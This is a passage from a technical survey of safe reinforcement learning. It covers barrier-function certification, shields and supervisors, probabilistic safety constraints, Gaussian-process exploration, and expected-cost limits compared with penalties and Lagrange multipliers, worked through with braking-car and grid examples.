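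On a real slippery surface at about 15 m/s, the learned policy drove more smoothly than a conventional planner and controller. Its peak sideways speed was 0.67 m/s, compared with 1.24 m/s, and its peak turning rate was 15.5 degrees per second, compared with 32.1. This was a single comparison with one stationary obstacle. Training constrained only the policy's expected cost, so it did not rule out brief excursions into states with a negative safety value.

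Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, combine reward and safety in a single value function. Their equation caps the value of future reward at the safety value, so an action with high expected reward that leads towards danger can score no higher than its safety value allows. Two networks learn together. One estimates how safe the current policy is, and the other uses that estimate to improve the policy.

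Because the equation compares reward with distance, the scale of the distance matters. The designer has to multiply it by a factor large enough that the cap doesn't interfere with safe actions. For a finite number of states, Rao and colleagues proved convergence to the best safe policy, under several assumptions, if this factor is at least

$$\frac{(2 - \gamma)\, R_{\max}}{(1 - \gamma)\, \delta_\Omega},$$

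where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward and $\delta_\Omega$ is the smallest safety value that occurs under the safe policies considered. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a largest reward of 1 and a smallest safety value of 0.1, the factor is 1,010. They warn that such large factors can make learning numerically unstable.

Rao and colleagues tested their method in 11 simulated tasks with an adversary that disturbed the agent. Its average safety cost was 0.00 in seven tasks and at most 0.03 in the others. In a task with a hopping robot, a separate safety filter had a lower cost, 0.00 against 0.03, but earned only about a third of the reward. Rao and colleagues say that their strict guarantee no longer holds once neural networks approximate the values.

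### How much error a guarantee can stand

Suppose that a learned value $\hat{V}$ differs from the exact $V$ by at most $e$ in every state. Requiring $\hat{V}(f(s, a)) > e$ then ensures that the next state has a positive safety value. This margin resembles the one for prediction errors, but it protects the agent for only one step. The true value of the next state may be barely above zero, and $\hat{V}$ may then be below $e$ for every action. If the agent picks the action with the highest $\hat{V}$, the true value can fall by up to $2e$, and this can happen again at the following step.

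For example, the car has 5 m to spare at (11, 6). With $\gamma = 0.8$, the constraint allows it to coast to (5, 6), because the discounted value from the table is 0.52 there. At (5, 6), the constraint allows no action, and the car crashes.

A small error is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a guarantee. The hand-made index with $k = 4$ differs from the exact safety value by 21 m at 10 m/s, but it still keeps the car safe. The guarantee depends on whether $\hat{V}$ is itself a valid barrier function. It must be zero or negative throughout $D$, and every state where it is positive must have an action that meets the barrier condition. An engineer can test both requirements without knowing $V$.

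### Certifying a learned value

The difficulty is that the requirements apply to every state, and training covers only a sample. Chen and colleagues point out that learned barrier functions need additional verification for this reason. Lipschitz constants offer one way to extend a check from a sample to the states in between. Define the surplus of a state as

$$c(s) = \max_a \hat{V}(f(s, a)) - (1 - \eta)\,\hat{V}(s).$$

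The barrier condition holds wherever the surplus is at least zero. If $\hat{V}$ has Lipschitz constant $K$, and $f$ has Lipschitz constant $K_f$ in the state for each action, then between two states a distance $r$ apart the surplus changes by at most

$$K\,(K_f + 1 - \eta)\, r.$$

Suppose every state with a positive $\hat{V}$ is within $r$ of a grid point. If the surplus at each of these grid points is at least this large, the condition also holds between them. With $K = 1$, $K_f = 1.2$, $\eta = 0.5$ and $r = 0.01$, the surplus must be at least 0.017.

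The exact safety value can fail this test. If the safest action leaves $V$ unchanged, as braking does for the car, the surplus is $\eta V(s)$, which shrinks to zero at the edge of the persistently safe set. A learned function has to be more conservative to pass, so that the best action clearly raises its value near the edge of its own safe set. Size is again a problem, because a grid with 100 points for each of the six variables in Jiang and colleagues' safety value would require $10^{12}$ checks.

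Another approach is to certify single decisions instead of the whole function. Li and colleagues, whose drone had to fly through a gate, do this after learning, using a value function designed to be Lipschitz continuous. Hsu and colleagues treat the learned policy as an "untrusted oracle" and have a supervisor check its proposed actions against a model before the machine acts.

For the braking car, such a supervisor could simulate the proposed action followed by full braking, and accept the action only if the car stops outside $D$. It would reject coasting at (11, 6), no matter how highly the network rates it, and accept coasting at (13, 6).

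This check needs one short simulation per decision, and an error in the learned value can no longer cause a crash. If the learned backup policy is poor, the supervisor only rejects some safe actions. But the supervisor depends entirely on the transition function being accurate. If the road is wet and braking reduces speed by only 1 m/s each second instead of 2, the car that coasted from (13, 6) to (7, 6) reaches (2, 5) and then hits the wall.

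## What if the next state is random or the transition function is unknown?

The car with a supervisor hit the wall because its transition function assumed a dry road. If the designer doesn't know whether the road will be wet or dry, no function $f(s, a)$ can give the next state. At best, the designer can give a probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ for each possible next state, so the next-state condition has to become a requirement on those probabilities.

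Suppose the robot's wheels slip in the pit grid, so that it moves in the chosen direction 90% of the time and in each of the other three directions 3.3% of the time. In cell (2, 1), just left of the pit, moving left, up or down was safe without slipping, but now each of these moves has a 3.3% chance of ending in the pit.

### Three readings of the condition

A designer can forbid any chance of entering $D$ at the next step, limit that chance to some small $\delta$ at every step, or limit the chance of entering $D$ at least once during an episode of $T$ steps.

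| Reading | Requirement | In cell (2, 1) of the slippery grid |
|---|---|---|
| Zero chance | $P(s' \in D \mid s, a) = 0$ | No action passes |
| Limit per step | $P(s' \in D \mid s, a) \le \delta$ | Left, up and down pass if $\delta$ is 4%, and nothing passes if it is 1% |
| Limit per episode | $P(s_t \in D \text{ for some } t \le T) \le \delta$ | The answer depends on what the agent does in every other cell |

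Anisimov and colleagues chose the zero-chance reading, which is too strict for the slippery grid. Cells (2, 1) and (3, 2) have no action that passes, so both are eliminated. The robot can slip into them from every neighbouring cell, so the neighbours are eliminated too, and this continues until only the goal is left. Anisimov and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that every state next to danger has at least one action with no chance of entering $D$. With that assumption, checking one step ahead is enough to keep the agent out of $D$ forever.

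A simple test certifies the region of parameters in which the method keeps every update. If a state has $k$ safe actions and the policy gives them a total probability above $k/(k+1)$, then the most probable action is safe. If an unsafe action were the most probable, it would be at least as probable as each of the $k$ safe ones, so their total probability could not exceed $k/(k+1)$. With three safe actions, the threshold is 75%.

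On a small grid with holes in the ice, ten policies learned a second task with no restriction on their updates. Afterwards, they still preferred a safe action in 88% of the first task's safety-critical states, but only 10% of their episodes on that task were safe. In another environment, where the agent must avoid poisoned apples, the unrestricted policies preferred a safe action in 93% of the safety-critical states, and all of their episodes were safe. The share of safe states is a poor predictor of episode safety because a single bad state on the agent's usual route can make every episode unsafe. With the restriction, both figures were 100% in both environments.

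A designer might instead require the expected distance to danger to be positive. This protects the agent less than any of the three readings, because it sets no limit on the chance of entering $D$. If an action has a 99% chance of ending 0.1 m inside $D$ and a 1% chance of ending 100 m away from it, the expected distance is about +0.9 m, so the requirement allows the action.

### How small risks add up

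Suppose each step has a 0.1% risk of entering $D$, independently of the others. The chance of staying out for 1,000 steps is $0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$, so the agent has about a 63% chance of entering $D$ at least once. Over 100 steps, the chance of entering $D$ is about 10%.

The designer can keep the total risk over 1,000 steps to at most 1% by limiting the risk to 0.001% per step. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, here 1,000 × 0.001% = 1%. This holds whether or not the steps are independent. If they are, the exact total is 0.995%, slightly below the bound.

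A limit per step can also mean that at each time $t$, at most 0.1% of episodes are in $D$. This doesn't determine what share of episodes ever enter $D$. The same 0.1% might be in $D$ at every step, or each episode might enter $D$ once, at a different time, so that none of them is safe. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) therefore defines safety for the whole trajectory.

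Paternain and colleagues could not optimise that probability directly, so they used an average over time. If the average chance of being in $D$ is at most $\delta/(T+1)$ over the $T+1$ states of an episode, the chances add up to at most $\delta$. By the union bound, the probability of entering $D$ at any point in the episode is then also at most $\delta$. Ordinary learning algorithms can work with such an average. For tasks without a fixed end, they discount later steps, and their guarantee then covers only a chosen number of steps.

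### Why unbounded noise rules out "never"

Gaussian noise can produce disturbances of any size, though very large ones are rare. Curi, Lederer and colleagues (2022) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters* that such noise will eventually push even a system at rest out of any bounded safe set, so they promise safety only for a finite number of steps.

Suppose a drone hovers 50 cm from a wall. Ten times a second, a gust moves it towards or away from the wall by a random Gaussian amount with a standard deviation of 10 cm, and the controller brings it back before the next gust. Each gust has about a 3 in 10 million chance of pushing the drone into the wall, so it hits the wall about once every four days. If it hovers 1 m away instead, the average time between hits is hundreds of trillions of years. The risk is not zero, and this figure depends on the Gaussian formula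 holding ten standard deviations out, where nobody has measurements.

The designer can still limit the total risk of an endless run by allowing less risk at each successive step. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) gives one schedule, which divides the total allowance by $\pi^2 (t+1)^2$ at step $t$. For a total of 1%, the first step may carry a risk of 0.1% and the thousandth about one in a billion. The agent can follow such a schedule only if it can keep reducing its risk, which the hovering drone can't do unless it keeps moving away from the wall. If the noise has a known bound, a margin larger than that bound makes it possible again to require that the agent never enter a dangerous state.

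### Exploring without knowing the transition function

Now suppose that the agent knows $D$ but has never tried any action. For any first action, some possible transition function leads into $D$, and the agent has no evidence to rule that function out. Standing still doesn't help, because that is also an action. An agent with no prior knowledge of the transition function therefore can't be certain that exploring is safe.

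Researchers usually start by giving the agent a set of states that they know to be safe. In *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2021), this set is a "closed" list of state-action pairs, where every state that can follow a listed pair also has an action on the list. So the agent can stay within the list forever, even if transitions are random.

To leave the safe set, the agent must learn about an action without trying it. In *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues assume that similar actions in similar states have similar results. For a deterministic $f$, they use Lipschitz constants $L_s$ for changes in the state and $L_a$ for changes in the action.

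For example, let $L_s = 1.2$ and $L_a = 1$, and suppose a robot at position 2.1 on a line could take action 0.7. Action 0.5 at position 2.0 previously led to position 2.5. The state differs by 0.1 and the action by 0.2, so the next position must be within 0.12 + 0.2 = 0.32 of 2.5, or between 2.18 and 2.82. Action 0.7 at position 2.3 previously led to position 3.0, so the next position must also be between 2.76 and 3.24. Together, these bounds put it between 2.76 and 2.82. If that whole interval is in the known safe set, the robot can safely try the action.

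The safe set can then grow to include any state where some action is certain to lead back into the set, so the agent always has a way back to its starting region. If the Lipschitz constants are too large, the agent explores more slowly, but the guarantee still holds.

Besides smoothness, an agent can use analogies to transfer knowledge. Roderick and colleagues give the example of a tightrope walker who practises close to the ground. If the two ropes behave in the same way, each step on the low rope is also evidence about the high one. Their agent receives a list of such analogies, with a limit on how much the transition probabilities can differ for each.

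They prove that, with high probability, the agent never takes a dangerous action, however long the run. This is possible because the remaining risk, that the agent has learned a wrong model, doesn't grow with every step as the risk from a gust of wind does. If the model's error bounds hold, they hold for the whole run, and the agent can choose actions that have no chance of leaving the safe set.

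Curi and colleagues assume that, with high probability, the true transition function differs from their model's prediction by at most $\beta\,\sigma(s, a)$ for every state $s$ and action $a$, where $\sigma$ is the model's estimate of its uncertainty and $\beta$ is a scaling factor. Their safeguard considers only actions after which a backup policy could recover under every model within these bounds, and looks for the one closest to the proposed action.

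### Gaussian-process exploration, step by step

A Gaussian process is a statistical model that estimates an unknown function from a few measurements. For every point, it gives a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, which is small near the measurements and grows with distance from them.

Wachi and Sui (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, use one to explore when the agent knows $f$ but not where the danger is. Their example is a rover on Mars, whose operators can judge the terrain only after it has landed. The transitions are deterministic, and the unknown function is the distance to danger $d(s)$. The rover starts in a region that the operators know to be safe and repeats these steps:

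1. It measures $d$ at its present position, with some noise, and updates the Gaussian process.
2. For each state it computes the confidence interval $\mu \pm \sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma$ and keeps only the part that overlaps with all its earlier intervals. The lower end, $l(s)$, is a cautious estimate of the distance to danger.
3. It extends these estimates with a Lipschitz constant $L$. A state $s$ counts as safe if some state $s'$ that the rover has already certified satisfies $l(s') - L\,\|s - s'\| \ge 0$.
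4. Of these states, it keeps those that it can reach in one move from the certified region.
5. It then removes every state from which it can't return to the certified region through states that count as safe.

The states that remain form the new certified region. For example, with $l(s') = 0.5$ and $L = 0.2$ per metre, the third step covers everything within 2.5 m of $s'$. The last step matters if a flat spot lies at the bottom of a crater. The spot may be harmless and easy to roll into, but if the rover can't climb out, every further move might be dangerous.

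Requiring a way back can exclude places where the agent could stay safely forever. Roderick and colleagues call these "safe islands" and exclude them on purpose, because an agent that enters one might never get back to the rest of its task.

Wachi and Sui also use the upper ends of the intervals to compute an optimistic region, which contains every state that might still turn out to be safe. Their rover first explores to enlarge the certified region, then looks for the most rewarding policy within it. The guarantee depends on $\beta$, which the designer calculates from the measurement noise, the permitted failure probability and an assumed limit on how irregular $d$ can be.

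### Shielding with a learned model

Goodall uses Gaussian processes to learn the transition function. He gives the agent a simple backup controller and a region around a resting point. Once the agent is in that region, the controller keeps it there despite any disturbances. Like the supervisor for the braking car, his shield simulates the proposed action followed by the backup controller's response, but it predicts a range of possible states at each step.

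The shield models the possible states at each step as a Gaussian distribution and computes an ellipsoid that contains most of the probability. It accepts the action if every ellipsoid over the next $N$ steps stays outside $D$ and the last one fits inside the backup region. Otherwise, the backup controller acts. If each accepted action carries a risk of at most $\varepsilon_t$, then by the union bound the total risk is at most $\sum_t \varepsilon_t$.

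The formula for the cloud saves a great deal of computing time compared with simulation. If an action has a risk of 0.01%, the chance of seeing no failure in $K$ simulated runs is $0.9999^K$, so the shield would need about 46,000 runs for every decision to push this chance below 1%. However, the formula assumes a Gaussian shape far into the tails, where Goodall can check it only to a limited extent. His cut-off for the ellipsoids comes from the one-dimensional normal distribution, so it limits the risk of crossing each boundary separately at each predicted step. With several boundaries and many steps, the total risk of one decision can exceed $\varepsilon_t$.

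He tested the method in ten simulated environments, with five runs each. At the end of training, the shielded agent had no violations in any of them. The table compares the agent with CPO and PPO-Lagrangian in four of the environments. These two standard algorithms limit the expected total cost, and neither had a backup controller.

| Environment | Shield: return, safe episodes | CPO: return, safe episodes | PPO-Lagrangian: return, safe episodes |
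|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a moving cart | 30.7, 100% | 152.0, 98.0% | 171.0, 81.1% |
| Car in a valley | 91.3, 100% | −30.4, 99.5% | 73.2, 88.4% |
| Obstacle close to the route | 22.9, 100% | 15.3, 93.9% | 34.2, 0% |
| Hopping robot | 1,000, 100% | 1,005, 97.6% | 624, 0% |

The shielded agent earned much less reward in the first environment, where the cart has to reach a target speed while balancing the pole. The hopping robot had a perfect record, but the shield intervened at every one of its 1,000 steps, and the robot earned only the bonus for staying upright and nothing for moving forward. Goodall attributes this to the backup region, which is hard to make large enough for a machine with 11 state variables and feet that hit the ground.

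The guaranteed safety levels range from 90% to 99% per episode, lower than the measured ones. Goodall gives the risk per step as $10^{-5}$ for most of the environments, but the 98% guarantee for the simplest pole-balancing task, which has 200 steps, is consistent with $10^{-4}$.

The agents committed violations early in training, before the Gaussian processes had enough data to estimate their own errors, and the shield had to learn from some of those violations.

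### A budget for risk

If the designer knows the transition probabilities, the agent can keep to a limit per episode exactly. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, first compute the smallest possible risk $\beta(s)$ of ever entering $D$ from each state (unrelated to the scaling factor above). It is 1 in $D$, and everywhere else

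$$\beta(s) = \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, \beta(s').$$

On the slippery grid, the robot's safest route is up to the top row, across it and down to the goal. This seven-move route has a total risk of about 0.4%. The five-move route passes through (3, 2), directly above the pit, where even the safest policy has a risk of 3.5%.

The usual way to solve this equation is to start with a risk of zero outside $D$ and raise it round by round. If the computation stops early, the result is too low. After one round, the starting cell still has a risk of zero, because the robot can't reach the pit in a single move. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use algorithms that also give an upper bound on the risk.

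The agent then carries a risk budget $q$, which starts at the permitted total $p$. When it chooses an action, it also decides how much budget it will have in each possible next state. It must assign at least $\beta(s')$ to each state $s'$, and the average over the possible next states must not exceed its current budget. In cell (2, 2), moving right towards (3, 2) requires a budget of at least 3.3%, so an agent with 1% can't choose that move with certainty, but it may choose at random between two moves if the average stays within its budget.

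This keeps the total risk of reaching $D$ to at most $p$, because a state in $D$ requires a budget of 100% and the expected budget never rises above $p$.

Tests of the shield covered a video-streaming buffer, four grid worlds and a version of Pacman with over 100,000 states. The permitted risk ranged from 0.1% to 5%. The shielded agents stayed within this limit throughout training in all six environments, and reached almost the maximum reward in the grid worlds. They learned more slowly than unprotected agents, especially where the shortest way led through lava. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian also seemed to learn the constraint, but neither earned a good reward in every environment.

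Hamel-De le Court and colleagues admit that knowing these probabilities is a strong assumption, but it covers only the part of the world that matters for safety. In Pacman, the shield needs a model of how the ghost moves but not of the coins.

### When the error bounds are wrong

If the robot on the grid slips 20% of the time instead of 10%, its smallest possible risk from the start is about 1.9%. No policy can then meet a 1% limit, but a shield that uses the old 10% figure would still let the robot set off. The zero-chance reading doesn't have this weakness because it depends only on which outcomes are possible, not how likely they are, but it fails if the designer has overlooked an outcome.

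In the example with the robot on a line, suppose the engineer had set $L_s$ to 0.5, although the true value is 1. The first observation would put the result between 2.25 and 2.75 and the second between 2.9 and 3.1, but the robot would end up at 2.8. Here the software can detect the mistake because the two intervals don't overlap. It has to check for this separately, because the formal test is whether all possible results are safe, and an empty set of results passes it.

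In Gaussian-process exploration, one mistake can lead to others. If the confidence intervals are too narrow, the rover may certify a dangerous state as safe, then use it in the next round to certify its neighbours. The way back may also cross terrain that is more dangerous than the model predicts. Only the starting region is certified independently of the model.

The guarantees in Goodall and Curi et al. include the chance that the error bounds are wrong. If the bounds have a 2% chance of failing, and the agent has a 1% risk of entering $D$ when they hold, the total risk is at most 3%. But the 2% depends on assumptions about how smooth the transition function is, and data from a dry road can't confirm that those assumptions hold on an icy one.

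With Goodall's shield, the backup controller remains safe inside its region even if the learned model is useless, provided the engineer has worked out that region correctly. The danger is that the shield lets the agent leave the region when the model has wrongly predicted that it can return. A designer can reduce this risk by keeping the agent inside the region until the model's predictions have matched enough real transitions.

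## How does this differ from a cost limit or a penalty?

The shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues limits the chance that an episode ever enters $D$. Most research on safe reinforcement learning limits a different number, the average total cost of an episode. To apply such a limit to a danger set, the designer gives each step in $D$ a cost of 1 and every other step a cost of 0. The expected-cost constraint with a budget $B$ is then

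$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c(s_t)\right] \le B, \qquad c(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \in D \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The sum counts the steps that the agent spends in $D$, and the constraint limits the average of that count over many episodes.

With $B = 0$, this is the same as requiring that the agent never enter $D$, with probability one. The count can't be negative, so its average is zero only if the count is zero in every episode, except for episodes with total probability zero.

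Any positive budget permits some entries into $D$. For example, a policy that is certain to spend one step in $D$ in every tenth episode meets a budget of 0.1. On the pit grid, the route through the pit returns 38.6 and the route around it returns 29.4. With a budget of 0.1, the best policy goes right from cell (2, 1) with probability 0.1 and up with probability 0.9, for an average return of 30.3. It uses the whole budget because the route through the pit has the higher return.

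The budget also limits the chance of entering $D$, because an episode that enters has a count of at least 1. With a budget of 0.1, at most 10% of episodes can enter. But a low chance of entering doesn't guarantee that the agent stays within the budget. An agent that enters in only 1% of episodes but stays for 50 steps each time has an average count of 0.5.

Many algorithms discount the cost like the reward, so a late visit to $D$ counts for less than an early one. With a discount factor of 0.99, a single step in $D$ after 230 steps adds slightly less than 0.1 to the discounted cost. A policy can therefore enter $D$ once in every episode and still meet a discounted budget of 0.1, provided it enters late enough. A budget of zero rules this out because any visit to $D$ adds a positive cost.

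### Which constraints can replace which?

Wachi and colleagues worked out how their seven kinds of constraint are related. They call a rewriting exact if the same policies satisfy both versions, and a conservative approximation if every policy that satisfies the new version also satisfies the old one.

| What the constraint limits | How it relates to the others |
|---|---|
| Expected visits to $D$ | A special case of expected total cost |
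| Expected total cost | Can be rewritten as a limit on the expected cost at each step |
| Chance of ever entering $D$ | Has only a conservative approximation, the undiscounted limit on expected visits |
| Expected cost at each step, with limits that vary over time | Covers both limits on expected totals |
| Total cost, with probability one | Can be rewritten as a limit on each step's cost with probability one |
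| Each step's cost, with probability one and a fixed limit | A special case of the version with varying limits |
| Each step's cost, with probability one and limits that vary over time | Covers both of the other limits that hold with probability one |

The step from a total to single steps uses the remaining budget $\eta_t$. It starts at $\eta_0 = B$, and after each step the agent subtracts the cost and adjusts for the discount:

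$$\eta_{t+1} = \frac{\eta_t - c(s_t)}{\gamma_c}.$$

Costs are never negative, so once the remaining budget falls below zero, it stays there. The total cost therefore stays within $B$ exactly when no step costs more than the budget remaining before it.

However, the designer can't write these new limits down in advance. Suppose the budget is 1 for an episode of two steps. One policy uses all of it on the first step and another uses all of it on the second, so both stay within it. Fixed limits that allow both policies must be at least 1 at each step, so they also allow a policy that uses 2 in total. In the proof for expected costs, the limit at each step is the average remaining budget under the policy, so it differs from policy to policy. In the version where the limit on the total must hold with probability one, the limit at each step depends on how much of the budget the agent has already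 used, so the state must include the remaining budget.

If every limit is zero and the cost is 1 inside $D$, all seven constraints require that the agent have no chance of being in $D$ at any step. They differ only when the designer sets a limit above zero.

Wachi and colleagues observe that algorithms that limit total cost usually aim for safety after convergence, while algorithms that require every step to meet a limit with probability one typically try to guarantee safety during training as well. The stricter constraints usually reduce reward somewhat.

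### The case for limiting an average

Ray, Achiam and Amodei of OpenAI argued for using expected costs in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. A cost limit solves one of the problems with penalties that Geibel and Wysotzki described. The designer picks an acceptable number of collisions and the algorithm finds the penalty that produces it, so the level of risk is a setting that someone can adjust and defend.

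The method also works with large neural networks. A total cost has the same mathematical form as a total reward, so a network that can learn to predict one can learn to predict the other. Wachi and colleagues give this as one reason expected-cost constraints are popular. These constraints also dominate the widely used software libraries.

Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026) argue in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* that an expected total cost spreads the danger of one state over the whole trajectory. But a car has to keep its distance from other vehicles at every time step, because a collision can happen in just one.

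Their reply is convincing when a single entry into $D$ is a disaster and the agent can avoid it. It is less convincing when harm adds up over repeated entries. If a bent axle only means a repair bill, the owner of the robot on the pit grid may accept one repair in ten trips. The reply is also less convincing when no policy can reduce the risk to zero, as on the slippery grid. The designer then has to accept some risk, and a limit on the chance of ever entering $D$ suits a disaster better than a limit on the average number of steps spent there.

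### How an algorithm finds the penalty

Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy and $J_c(\pi)$ for its expected cost. The standard method introduces a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ and looks for the policy that maximises

$$J(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_c(\pi) - B).$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, this is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem with a penalty of $\lambda$ for each unit of cost. After improving the policy, the algorithm updates the multiplier:

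$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(J_c(\pi) - B)\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size. The penalty rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under.

On the pit grid, the route through the pit is worth about 9.2 more than the detour, so the critical penalty is about 9.2. Suppose the budget is 0.1, $\alpha = 1$, and the algorithm finds the best deterministic policy in every round. When the penalty is below 9.2, the robot always drives through the pit, which is 0.9 over budget, so the penalty rises by 0.9. When the penalty is above 9.2, the robot always takes the detour, and the penalty falls by 0.1. In the long run, the robot uses the pit in about one round in ten. The average over rounds meets the budget, but each round's policy enters the pit either in every episode or in none, and an engineer who stops training at an arbitrary round gets one of those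 two policies.

With a budget of zero, the penalty never falls, because no policy has a negative cost. It rises until it passes 9.2, then stops because the robot no longer enters the pit. A multiplier with a zero budget is therefore a penalty that grows until it is large enough to keep the agent out of the dangerous states, provided some finite penalty can.

### How large must a penalty be?

Suppose a shortcut adds 10 to the agent's reward and enters $D$ with probability 0.01. A penalty $p$ for entering $D$ lowers the expected reward by $0.01p$, so it deters the agent only if $p$ exceeds 1,000. If the probability is 0.001, the penalty has to exceed 10,000. Rarer accidents require larger penalties, and a designer who doesn't know the probabilities can't calculate how large. Dalal and colleagues had a similar difficulty when they tried to tune a penalty near the boundary.

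Deterministic transitions make the problem easier, because an action either leads into $D$ or it doesn't. The robot enters the pit on its second move, so the discount reduces a one-off penalty for entering by a tenth. With a penalty of 10, the straight route has a return of 29.6, still above the detour's 29.4, while a penalty of 11 lowers it to 28.7, below the detour's.

A delay between the mistake and the accident raises the threshold. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* treats states in $D$ as final. An agent that enters stays there and receives a reward of $-C$ at every later step. Suppose that an unsafe action, meaning one after which the agent can't avoid $D$, always leads into $D$ within $H$ moves, counting the action itself. If ordinary rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, the agent can earn at most $r_{\max}$ for $H$ steps before the charges begin.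 By staying safe it earns at least $r_{\min}$ forever. The safe action is better if

$$\frac{(1 - \gamma^H)\, r_{\max} - \gamma^H C}{1 - \gamma} < \frac{r_{\min}}{1 - \gamma},$$

which gives

$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^H} - r_{\max}.$$

For the braking car, let the rewards lie between 0 and 1 and let $\gamma = 0.99$. With a top speed of 6 m/s, an unsafe action leads into the wall within 3 moves, so $C$ must exceed about 0.03. With a top speed of 30 m/s, the crash can take up to 15 moves, so $C$ must exceed about 0.16. If the crash could come 500 moves later, $C$ would have to exceed 151. $C$ is a penalty per step that continues forever, so the total discounted penalty is a hundred times as large.

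The result requires deterministic transitions, known bounds on the reward and a fixed $H$. The designer can set $C$ higher than necessary, since every value above the threshold works.

*Safe Value Functions* proves a more general result for a one-off penalty. For deterministic systems with bounded rewards and mild assumptions on the dynamics, some finite penalty makes every optimal policy safe and optimal for the original constrained problem. The agent must start in the persistently safe set, and $D$ must be closed and final.

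A policy that enters $D$ after $t$ steps incurs a discounted penalty of only $\gamma^t p$, which can be small if failure is distant. A policy that never enters $D$ incurs no penalty, so raising $p$ further doesn't change which safe policy is best.

According to the paper, the smallest sufficient penalty is often impossible to compute. In practice, an extremely large penalty can hinder exploration and make the numerical problem unstable, so the designer wants one that is large enough but not much larger. The theorem also covers only the optimal policy, not the policies the agent uses while learning.

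### Penalties when the outcome is random

*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) allows random transitions and gives a threshold without a discount. Its episodes end in either a goal or an unsafe state. It defines a safe policy as one with the lowest achievable probability of ending in an unsafe state. That probability may be well above zero.

Their penalty depends on two properties of the environment. The diameter $N$ is the longest expected time to the end of an episode, over all starting states and all policies that are certain to finish. The controllability $\Delta$ measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of a safe ending. For each pair of policies, it takes the largest difference in that chance over all starting states, and then the smallest such difference over all pairs. The penalty must exceed

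$$(R_{\max} - R_{\min})\,\frac{N}{\Delta},$$

and it must also be at least as bad as the worst ordinary reward. The numerator limits how much reward the agent could gain by taking a risk, and $\Delta$ is the smallest difference in risk that the penalty has to outweigh. With a possible gain of 10 and a difference of 0.01, this is again 1,000.

Under the literal definition of $\Delta$, the formula gives an infinite penalty, because two different detours around the pit are equally safe from every cell and the difference between them is zero. The definition makes more sense if $\Delta$ is the smallest nonzero difference.

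Nangue Tasse and colleagues illustrate the formula with a chain of four states. The unsafe state is one step from the start and the goal is two steps away, with a reward of −1 per move. If actions always work, an agent that receives a penalty of less than 2 for entering the unsafe state prefers it to the goal, because the episode ends sooner. When a parameter $p$ makes the outcomes random, the controllability falls as $1 - 2p$. At $p = 0.49$ it is only 0.02, which alone multiplies the required penalty by 50.

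The paper also claims that every smaller penalty produces an unsafe policy. Its own test on the chain contradicts this, because a penalty without the factor $N$ was enough when $p$ was close to 0.5. The formula is best read as giving a sufficient penalty, not the smallest one.

Calculating $N$ and $\Delta$ requires examining every policy, so in practice the agent estimates the penalty while it learns. It tracks the highest and lowest values it has predicted for any state, and uses the difference as the penalty whenever it enters an unsafe state. This estimate assumes $\Delta = 1$. In a random environment, the estimate grows only after accidents have lowered the predicted values.

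The researchers compared this method with TRPO, a standard unconstrained algorithm, and with CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian, which limit expected cost. They ran each algorithm ten times on a modified Safety Gym task, in which a simulated robot had to reach a goal among obstacles and any collision ended the episode with a reward of −1. CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian still failed relatively often, even with a cost limit of zero, which in theory forbids all collisions. The learned penalty greatly reduced failures but also lowered returns.

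A cost limit of zero is mathematically equivalent to complete avoidance of unsafe states, but that equivalence doesn't carry over to what an algorithm learns. The comparison doesn't show that penalties are better in general, because the penalty method applies only to unsafe states that end the episode, and the trained agents were very cautious.

### Why each state needs its own multiplier

A single multiplier controls only the average risk over all starting states. Suppose half of all episodes start at A, where a shortcut through $D$ gains 2, and half start at B, where one gains 50. With an average risk budget of 0.1, the best policy never takes the shortcut at A and takes it 20% of the time at B. The average risk is exactly 0.1, but the risk from B is 0.2. The multiplier settles at 50, which makes the agent indifferent to the shortcut at B and far exceeds the gain at A.

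If the designer wants a limit of 0.1 for each starting state separately, the multiplier has to be 2 at A and 50 at B. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* likewise argues that a single multiplier tends to make a policy too cautious in safe regions and still unsafe in hazardous ones. With a limit of zero, the theorem about finite penalties implies that one very large multiplier could in principle work for every state, but it would bring back the practical problems of very large penalties.

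A machine with continuous states has infinitely many, so software can't store a multiplier for each one and instead uses a neural network to compute the multiplier from the state. The network is harder to train than a single multiplier. Raising the multiplier near an obstacle also raises it at safe states nearby. When the policy stops visiting a hazard, the network can lose the high multiplier it learned there. The multiplier also lags behind changes in the policy, so the agent can alternate between too much risk and too much caution.

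The 2026 method makes two changes to stabilise training. Let $F(s)$ be the discounted number of future violations from state $s$. Besides the usual term $\lambda(s)F(s)$, the policy pays a quadratic penalty, which responds to violations at once, before the multiplier has caught up. The algorithm also calculates the multiplier that each state should have next,

$$\lambda_{\text{target}}(s) = \max\left(0,\; \lambda(s) + \rho F(s)\right),$$

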